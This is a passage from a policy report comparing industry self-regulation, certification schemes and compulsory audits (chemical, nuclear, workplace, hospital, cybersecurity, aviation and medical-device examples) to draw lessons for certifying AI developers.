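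Neither study tests why the programme had opposite effects. A plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Members met regularly to exchange good practice, and they had more reason to use what they learned when it saved them money. Membership could also have reassured outsiders who would otherwise have pressed them to cut emissions.

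### What outside auditors added

In 2002 the association announced that it would require members to hire independent auditors. The conference draft *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the old programme no longer required much, because laws and regulations by then covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Certification began in 2005, and every member had until the end of 2007 to pass audits at its headquarters and at a sample of its plants. Members then had to renew the certificate every three years.

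Because the rule changed for all members at once, researchers could compare how accident rates changed among members and non-members over the same period. If accidents per 100 plants fell from 4 to 3 among members and from 3 to 2 among non-members, researchers would attribute none of the fall to certification, since both rates fell by 1. This comparison accounts well for selection if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

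Two studies used this approach on data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but their results suggest that auditors did not fix the programme.

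This may be partly because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but left the choice of goals to the company. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the Illinois audit have the same limitation.

### Workplaces that earn fewer inspections

A government can be more selective than a trade association. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, sets out the entry requirements at the time. A site needed:

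- a safety management system that had been running for at least a year;
- no current enforcement action, and no wilful violations in the previous three years;
- injury and illness rates below its industry's average.

Three to five OSHA staff then spent about four days at the site, checking its records and interviewing workers. Sites that passed no longer had routine inspections, although OSHA still investigated deaths, serious injuries and complaints. OSHA reviewed the top-rated sites again every three to five years. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) now requires seven elements in the management system instead of four, and adds honours for sites that have kept top status for 15 or 25 years.

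Very few workplaces take part. In 2008 the programme had 2,174 sites out of about 8.6 million, or one in 4,000. Those sites employed about 0.8% of private-sector workers, so uptake was some 30 times higher when measured by workers, but still very low. The number of sites peaked at 2,436 in 2010, according to *Growth in VPP tails off*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN. Williams (2025), in *Testimony to the United States House of Representatives Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, put it at nearly 1,900, when the country had more than 10 million workplaces. Williams runs the participants' association and had no reason to understate the figure. Relief from routine inspections is probably a weak incentive for employers that are rarely inspected.

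#### Are the members safer?

*Voluntary Protection Programs*, OSHA's evaluation for 2024, reports that injury rates at 1,006 member sites outside construction averaged 53% below those of their industries. But OSHA only admits sites with low rates. Suppose half the warehouses in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have four. If only the safer half can join, members' injury rates will be a third below the industry average of three, even if joining changes nothing.

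Luck can also get a site through the injury test. In 2008 OSHA began letting a site pass on its latest year alone instead of its three-year average. In the same industry, an average site with 50 workers would have a mean of 1.5 injuries a year. If injuries are independent, it has about a 56% chance of at most one injury in a given year, which would put it below the industry average. This matters because 39% of the sites in 2008 had fewer than 100 workers.

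GAO found that OSHA did not reliably remove sites that no longer qualified for its voluntary programme. In 2007, 12% of sites had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. Workers died at 30 sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another site kept top status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death. ISHN's *OSHA's Barab at VPPPA* reproduces a later speech to participants in which a senior OSHA official acknowledged the problem.

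The injury figures were unreliable too. In GAO's sample, 35% of the sites with usable data had reported injury rates that differed from what OSHA found when it visited. One site reported zero injuries when the true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees said managers used the programme's targets to press them not to report injuries, so the programme may have rewarded sites for underreporting as well as for being safe.

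OSHA had commissioned Gallup to study the programme's effect, but GAO judged the study unreliable because only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study did not account for other possible causes of lower injury rates. GAO also noted that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA's 2024 evaluation still compares members with industry averages.

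The U.S. Congress is considering the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (2026), which would make the programme permanent. A House committee sent the bill forward in March. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, opposes it in its *Letter Opposing Legislation That Would Reduce OSHA's Ability to Effectively Protect Workers*, arguing that the programme "lacks guardrails to prevent misuse". A state that offered certified AI developers lighter oversight would need to answer the same objection, at least by promptly removing a developer from the certification programme after a serious incident.

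### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every US nuclear operator joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' shared risk. Another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a careful operator had a strong interest in how the worst one behaved.

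INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. The team watches people work and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the operators' chief executives learn at their meetings how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums. Since the operators own the insurer, they would share the cost of a careless member's accident.

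The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, stands behind INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission INPO's assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Suppose a poor rating adds $2 million a year to a plant's insurance premium and a shutdown costs the plant $1 million a day. Two days of closure would cost as much as a year's increase in premiums, so an operator willing to pay the higher premium would still have to worry about the regulator.

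Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. This is hard to test statistically because every operator belongs to INPO, which removes selection bias but leaves no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms tend to join a programme at the same time. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement in plant safety can't all be attributed to INPO. The case for INPO's effectiveness rests on Rees's detailed account of how it changed operators' behaviour.

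### Better results from an environmental standard

The statistical evidence about certificates is more hopeful for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Outside certifiers audit organisations against it, as they do with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues review the research and describe a 2005 study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash as one of the two most systematic. Potoski and Prakash followed certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones cut their emissions more. Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion in 2006 using a different method to make the groups comparable. However, a 2005 study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions. Vidovic and colleagues give little weight to several early studies with favourable results, because they relied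 on surveys in which the managers who had chosen certification probably also judged its success.

Responsible Care modelled its 2005 certification on ISO 14001, yet only ISO 14001 seems to have reduced pollution. This may be because sites usually choose to pay for an ISO 14001 audit, while Responsible Care imposed audits on all members, including those with no interest in changing. If so, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may come from motivated managers, and their effect could be hard to separate from that of the certificate even with a careful statistical comparison.

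### Which conditions do AI developers share?

| Programme | Outside check | Strongest penalty | Does one member's accident hurt the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | None required | Expulsion, never used | Yes | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Accredited auditors | Loss of membership | Yes | No detectable gain from auditors |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA staff | Return of routine inspections | Very little | Unknown |
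| INPO | Staff from INPO and other operators | Regulator closes the plant | Yes, severely | Rees judged it a success |
| ISO 14001 | Accredited auditors | Loss of certificate | Very little | Larger emission cuts in the two most systematic studies |

A shared reputation was not enough to make chemical companies cleaner, and adding auditors made no measurable difference. INPO combined both with a penalty that operators had to take seriously. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that effective programmes judge compliance impartially and discipline members through outside organisations or the threat of regulation. That is reasonable, but the ISO 14001 results show that a programme may sometimes work without a powerful regulator's backing, and a handful of programmes is too few to establish which condition matters most.

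Like nuclear operators, leading AI developers are few in number, and an accident at one could lead to regulation of them all. But King and Lenox warn that a trade association whose members share a reputation can protect that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing the danger.

Competition is a bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator didn't lose customers by showing another how it ran its control room. AI developers compete hard for customers and staff, and a detailed safety review might show reviewers from one developer how a rival trains its models. An INPO for AI would probably need reviewers who don't work for competitors. METR's staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to this.

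The threat of government enforcement is also weak in the United States, since Illinois relies on modest fines and its audit cannot delay a release. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord links a developer's insurance to its audit. The European Commission has much stronger powers over model providers, but has had them only since August 2026.

The chemical results also suggest that voluntary schemes will do more to reduce risks to the developer itself, such as an AI agent damaging the company's own systems, than risks to people outside the company. The 2023 White House commitments do not fit this pattern well, because companies showed the least evidence of protecting their models from theft, which would hurt them directly.

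Testing such predictions will be harder than it was for chemicals. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. State laws now require large AI developers to report critical incidents whether or not they join a voluntary programme, which will help. But there are fewer than a dozen leading developers, compared with 1,500 chemical firms, and that is too few for any statistical method to do much about selection bias. Researchers will have to rely more on evaluators' accounts from inside particular companies.

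## What makes an optional certificate nearly universal?

An optional certificate becomes nearly universal when an insurer, a large customer or a public payer makes it hard for companies to do business without it, even if no general law requires it. About three-quarters of American hospitals hold a private accreditation that Medicare accepts. By contrast, about 3% of British employers hold a government-backed cybersecurity certificate that is compulsory only for certain contracts. High uptake does not guarantee better safety, though, since patients in accredited hospitals do about as well as those in hospitals that state officials inspect instead.

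### An electrical mark with insurers behind it

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on many American electrical goods, started with insurers' money. William Merrill ran its first test in March 1894, in a small laboratory above a fire patrol station. According to UL's *Our History*, he had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations. The insurers had reason to help because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building.

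Other pressures built up later. Suppose a company makes a lamp today and decides not to have it tested. In most of the United States it may legally sell the lamp, but it will run into several obstacles:

- Insurers may object to untested equipment in a building they cover.
- States and cities have turned the National Electrical Code, a private document first published in 1897, into local law. Their inspectors usually look for a recognised laboratory's mark before they approve equipment.
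- Many large retailers won't stock the lamp, because they could face lawsuits if it caught fire.
- OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, requires employers to use laboratory-approved versions of most electrical equipment. UL is one of several laboratories it recognises.

The lamp's maker can still skip the test, but many of its potential customers aren't allowed to buy an untested lamp. OSHA's rule came only in the 1970s, some 80 years after Merrill's first test. The mark's effect on safety is hard to isolate because wiring, circuit breakers and building codes improved over the same period.

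Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that Fathom modelled its AI certification proposal on UL, and that promoters present the idea as an alternative to state regulation. UL's history supports having a private body write and apply safety standards, but it is a poor argument for doing without regulation, because two of the four pressures on the lamp maker have the force of law. UL now sells AI assessments aligned with a standard called UL 3115, according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, but building inspections do not cover chatbots.

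### Hospitals that need Medicare's money

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions on safety and quality. Since Congress created the programme in 1965, hospitals have been able to prove this through private accreditation, usually from the Joint Commission, or through an inspection by a state agency. A hospital that refuses both gives up its Medicare income, which most could not afford to lose.

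In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) studied 4,400 hospitals reviewed between 2014 and 2017. Accrediting organizations had accredited 3,337 of them (76%), including 2,847 accredited by the Joint Commission, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063. Medicare funding made some kind of inspection nearly unavoidable, but about a quarter of hospitals still chose state review. Medicare doesn't fully explain the 76% either, because the Joint Commission was already accrediting hospitals in the 1950s, before Medicare began.

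The study then compared results for more than 4.2 million patients. Among those with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals. The difference was not statistically significant by the study's test. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer patients return within 30 days (22.4% compared with 23.2%). Joint Commission accreditation was no better than accreditation by its lesser-known competitors, as *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) also reported.

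Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, as saying that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have the Joint Commission's accreditation. That should have made accreditation look better than it was, but accredited hospitals did little better than the comparison hospitals. Those hospitals had inspections too, so the study can't show whether patients would be worse off if nobody inspected hospitals.

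Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons, citing 170 published statistical analyses. Of these, 79% favoured accreditation or certification and only 2% were negative. Pellegrini also reasonably argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation aims to improve. The tally is less persuasive, because it weights weak and strong studies equally and omits unpublished research.

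The effect of an inspection may also be temporary. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected without warning between 2008 and 2012. About 7.0% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were watching. An annual audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness, which is an argument for keeping evaluators inside the company all year, as METR now does at Anthropic.

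### Cyber Essentials and the British government's contracts

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to adopt five basic protections against common cyberattacks. To get the ordinary certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the company's systems, DSIT explains. Both certificates last a year. A supplier needs a certificate to bid for government contracts that involve handling financial or personal data, according to the government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*.

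Certifiers issued fewer than 500 Cyber Essentials certificates in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. They averaged about 4,100 a month in the year to March 2025. The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre divides that year's 49,248 certificates into 37,298 ordinary ones and 11,950 at the Plus level. Plus holders also have an ordinary certificate, so the total overstates the number of certified organisations by about a third.

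The headline figure of more than 215,000 certificates since 2014 is even less useful, because each annual renewal counts as another certificate. In the first quarter of 2025, three-quarters of the 10,064 ordinary certificates were renewals, according to figures in SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Essentials Adoption Increases in 2025*.

CyberSmart, a company that sells Cyber Essentials certification, gives the share of British employers of each size that held a certificate in the year to June 2026:

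| Size of employer | Share with a certificate |
|---|---|
| Large | 52% |
| Medium | 24% |
| Small | 7.4% |
| Micro | 1.4% |

Since 96.7% of employers are small or micro firms, the overall share is only about 3%. According to government figures reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, 59% of large businesses are aware of the scheme, compared with 14% of all businesses. When a buyer demands a certificate, the supplier learns that the scheme exists and has a reason to join.

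It is harder to say how much of the growth comes from government contracts. The contract rule also dates from 2014, so there is no long period without it for comparison. In a survey of certified organisations, the most common motive was meeting the requirements of a government contract, but only 35% gave it. Private customers can apply similar pressure, and CyberSmart points out that a firm that certifies "to reassure its customers" may have had little more choice than one whose contract requires it.

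In insurance data, organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim than those without one. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that certification reduces incidents, because selection bias probably explains part of the difference.

St. James's Place, one of Britain's largest wealth managers, asked the more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to get the Plus certificate, and NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by around 80%. This is somewhat better evidence because the request went to the whole network, so the result depends less on which firms were keen to join. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened security in other ways at the same time.

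### The Pentagon's plan to check 80,000 suppliers

The US defence department had more buying power than St. James's Place and tried to use it on a far larger scale. Since 2017, suppliers that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements. For eight years, the department mostly accepted suppliers' word that they complied. In 2019, its inspector general found that they were not consistently meeting the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that a 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation.

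The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it created in 2020 and simplified in 2024. It planned to introduce the scheme in four steps:

| Start date | What suppliers would need |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | A self-assessment |
| 10 November 2026 | An outside assessment every three years, for many suppliers with sensitive information |
| November 2027 | A government assessment, for the most critical information |
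| November 2028 | The appropriate level for every covered contract |

About six months before the second step, only 1,042 of the 76,598 companies that needed outside certification had it, or 1.4%, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. By mid-August about 2,000 had it, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors. If the two counts are comparable, certifications nearly doubled in about three months, which suggests that the deadline was prompting companies to get certified. But 2,000 was still only 2.6% of the companies that needed certification.

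On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second step. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had compared the number of auditors with the number of suppliers and concluded that "the math just simply doesn't math", as quoted in SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*.

#### Too few assessors, or too few ready suppliers?

Davies was right about the totals, but assessors were not busy. *CMMC Bottleneck*, from ISI, a company that sells compliance services, estimates that assessors had the capacity for 1,496 assessments in one month and used only 8% of it. Many suppliers evidently were not ready and expected to fail.

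There would have been a real shortage of assessors if all 76,598 companies had become ready. At 1,496 assessments a month, assessors could handle about 18,000 companies a year and would need more than four years to assess them all. Certificates last three years, so renewals alone would eventually require about 25,500 assessments a year. But the number of certified assessors grew quickly, from 633 in late 2025 to more than 1,100 by August 2026. The department could have issued waivers in the meantime, but GAO had warned in March that frequent waivers might undermine the scheme's purpose.

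#### What the suspension saved

Cost was the main reason given publicly for the suspension. SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimated that a small firm could spend about $593,800 on a certification that requires an outside assessment, or $388,600 if it were allowed to assess itself. By those figures, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, because most of the money is spent on meeting the standard. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. It left out the cost of fixing security weaknesses because, it argued, suppliers should have fixed them years earlier.

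The pressure had also spread further than the department intended. CSIS describes large contractors demanding outside certification from subcontractors that handled no sensitive information, in case they did later. The demand gives the large contractor some protection, but the subcontractor bears most of the cost. New suppliers were at a disadvantage too, since they might have to pay for certification before winning their first contract.

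During the pause, suppliers assess themselves and the government checks a few, so the department is again relying mainly on the method that failed before. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, while the contractors reporting them doubted their accuracy. The Cyber AB told the department that its own self-assessment had been less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It explained that staff who report a gap may look to their bosses as if they have done a poor job. The Cyber AB depends on outside certification for its existence, but its explanation is convincing and would apply equally to an AI developer's safety team.

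More than half of the 1,100-plus responses to the department's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from contractors that would have had to spend money under the scheme. Assessors had the opposite interest, and in December one of them, a Florida firm, sued the Pentagon, arguing that the department had skipped the public rulemaking process, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026). Companies that might become AI auditors now have an example of a government inviting private firms to build a certification industry and then suspending the demand for it.

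### Singapore's labels for home devices

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme is voluntary for most manufacturers but compulsory for those that make home routers. Since October 2020 it has rated internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart lights, on four levels. The two lower levels rely on the manufacturer's own declaration, and the two upper levels require laboratory tests. In 2021 the government made the lowest level compulsory for home routers because an attacker who controls a router can often reach everything connected to it.

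Every new router on legal sale should therefore meet at least the first level, while a camera maker has to decide whether shoppers will notice a label. A fair comparison would use the share of router models and the share of camera models that have a label, which requires counting the models on sale as well as the labels. The two groups also affect each other, because a company that has already labelled its router can label its camera more cheaply.

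The certification levels of routers could also show whether a compulsory minimum discourages further effort. If manufacturers certify most routers only at the first level, which includes basics such as avoiding a shared default password, the law has ensured that every router is checked, but not thoroughly. If they certify many at the laboratory-tested levels, they must be getting some benefit from customers that the law does not provide.

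### Who could apply this pressure for AI?

The older schemes differ in who made it costly to stay out and in how far that pressure reached.

| Scheme | Who makes staying out costly | Uptake | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL's electrical mark | Insurers, retailers, inspectors and employers | Widespread, but no reliable share | Plausible, hard to isolate |
| Hospital accreditation | Medicare, which also accepts state inspection | 76% of hospitals | Little or no gain over state inspection |
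| Cyber Essentials | Government and some private customers | About 3% of employers, 52% of large ones | Fewer insurance claims, partly because of who joins |
| CMMC outside certification | The Pentagon | About 2.6% of suppliers that need it | Unknown |
| Singapore's device labels | The law, for routers only | Required for all new routers; share of other devices unknown | Unknown |

#### Health payers

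Medicare is the most obvious candidate for medical AI. It could make certification a condition of payment, much as OSHA controls what electrical equipment employers may use. Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, makes $10 million a year in profit from its hospital triage tool, and a certificate costs $1 million. If hospitals could not use the tool without one, Tern would certify it. Medicare would have a financial reason to care about the certification result, because it pays for much of the treatment that follows a bad decision. But it would have little reason to ask whether the model behind the tool could help someone make a biological weapon.

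#### Insurers

Fire insurers supported UL because they paid for fire damage, and the nuclear operators' mutual insurer uses safety ratings to set premiums for a similar reason. An AI insurer would have less reason to reward safety because its policies limit what it pays. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if Tern's policy pays out at most $50 million, the safeguard saves the insurer only $50,000 a year in expected claims, so the insurer won't offer a discount larger than that.

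Insurers could do more about frequent, smaller losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because they would soon have enough claims to tell whether certified agents caused fewer of them. For catastrophes, a legislature would have to require much larger policies before insurers had a strong interest in certificates. Insurers might then refuse to sell those policies.

#### Governments as customers

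A government has better reasons than an insurer to worry about catastrophe, because it would have to deal with the consequences. The shortage of auditors would also be easier to manage in AI than in defence, since there are fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, compared with almost 80,000 defence suppliers that need certification.

The small number of developers also weakens the government's bargaining position. Pentagon officials paused CMMC partly because they feared losing suppliers. "We are keeping more companies" in the defence industry, Under Secretary Michael Duffey told reporters, according to DefenseScoop. An official would find it even harder to turn away one of the few companies that build the best models. Losing the business might not matter much to the developer either, since a government contract worth $500 million a year would be less than 1% of annual revenue for a company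 of Anthropic's size.

#### Cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google resemble UL's retailers, because their cloud services sell access to other companies' models. If all three asked for a certificate, a small developer would have trouble reaching corporate customers without one. But they also build competing models and have invested in other developers, so a rival might reasonably suspect their motives, and a joint rule could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to customers and could manage without the three cloud services more easily than a start-up could.

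These customers and distributors would have little influence over a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use, because it wouldn't need anyone to buy the model.

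## Does compulsory certification deliver full coverage and honest audits?

A mandate can legally cover every company and still leave many of them without a proper check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, about three in ten of the factories that apparently had to file a pollution audit with the government did not do so, and many of the audits that were filed were false. Both of the Boeing 737 Max airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had the certificates the law required. Legal coverage, the share of companies that a law requires to take part, is therefore different from real scrutiny, the share that a competent and honest examiner checks.

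### Gujarat's experiment with honest auditors

The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from Gujarat, where the High Court ruled in 1996 that factories with high pollution potential must be audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify those who cheated. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

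Everyone involved nevertheless thought the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to carry out, but factories paid an average of 24,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. The other half had four changes:

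- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit, but when engineers measured again, 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied, and the reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Better incentives made the same firms more honest, since those that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them.

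Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate by between a third and a half.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit.

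The reform did not get more factories to file. The table applies the experiment's average rates to 100 factories that each owe one pollution reading.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings due | 100 | 100 |
| Readings filed | 69 | 70 |
| Filed readings that falsely show compliance | 20 | 4 |
| Filed readings without that fault | 49 | 66 |

Some of the factories that filed no report had closed or were not covered by the rule, so the true filing rate was higher. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding audits under the old system, and making auditors more honest does not help when a factory files no report.

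The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Over a longer period, auditors and the engineers who checked them might learn to collude. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds this kind of research. Software now assigns auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. A company can therefore pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

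### Workplace inspections by lottery

A government inspector has less reason to please the company, because the company neither chooses nor pays the inspector. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces randomly selected for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates have wide ranges of uncertainty, about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or company survival.

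The researchers didn't have the full list from which the authorities drew workplaces to inspect, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. For that reason, the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate.

A later study of 13,251 workplaces across the country used a true lottery and found a smaller effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect at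 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries, over five years. The estimates probably differ partly because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, and the lower estimate does not account for those visits.

Inspections therefore seem to help, but most workplaces don't get one. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, has authority over about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving regulatory targeting* (2024). If OSHA and its state partners visited 1% a year in rotation, they would inspect each workplace once a century.

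Choosing the right workplaces to inspect can make up for some of this. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using predictions of where inspections would help most. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) puts the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in benefits over a decade. An AI regulator would find it harder to predict which inspections would prevent catastrophes, because it would have no long record of past ones.

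### How the 737 Max passed

Legal coverage of American airlines' passenger aircraft is about as complete as a mandate can make it, because no airline may carry passengers in an aircraft that lacks official approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Aircraft manufacturers do some of the checking themselves under a programme that Congress mandated, according to Good Morning America. Employees paid by Boeing examine its designs on the FAA's behalf. This saves the government from hiring many more engineers with detailed knowledge of each aircraft, but it ties the checker to the company even more closely than in Gujarat.

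In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 Max as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The Max had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Two Max crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance did not adequately address new technology in an old design. The inspector general also concluded that the system did not ensure Boeing's in-house checkers were independent enough.

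The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2016, one of the in-house checkers had raised concerns within Boeing but not passed them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died". Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the watchdog's findings support much of it.

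AI certifiers could easily make a similar mistake, because developers often release a new model as an update to an old one. If an auditor examined only the parts the developer described as new, it could miss a dangerous interaction between those parts and the rest of the system.

The FAA took over the final checks on every new 737 Max in 2019 and on every 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternate weeks. They reached similar findings, so in July 2026 the FAA decided to let Boeing resume the checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Comparing results is a sensible way to test an in-house checker, though Boeing's staff may have taken more care because they knew about the comparison.

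These final checks test whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly, so they would not have revealed the design fault in MCAS. They can also miss production faults. A panel flew off a 737 Max in mid-air in January 2024, more than four years after the FAA took over approvals of those aircraft. Moving a check from the company to the government removes one conflict of interest but doesn't by itself make the check thorough.

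### Europe's queue for medical devices

The European Union had too few certifiers for medical devices when stricter rules began to apply in May 2021. Most devices that carry more than a low risk need a certificate from a notified body, an outside certifier designated under EU rules. These bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and only 18 had done so in 2020 and 25 in 2021, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association.

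The next table uses cumulative figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 12 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
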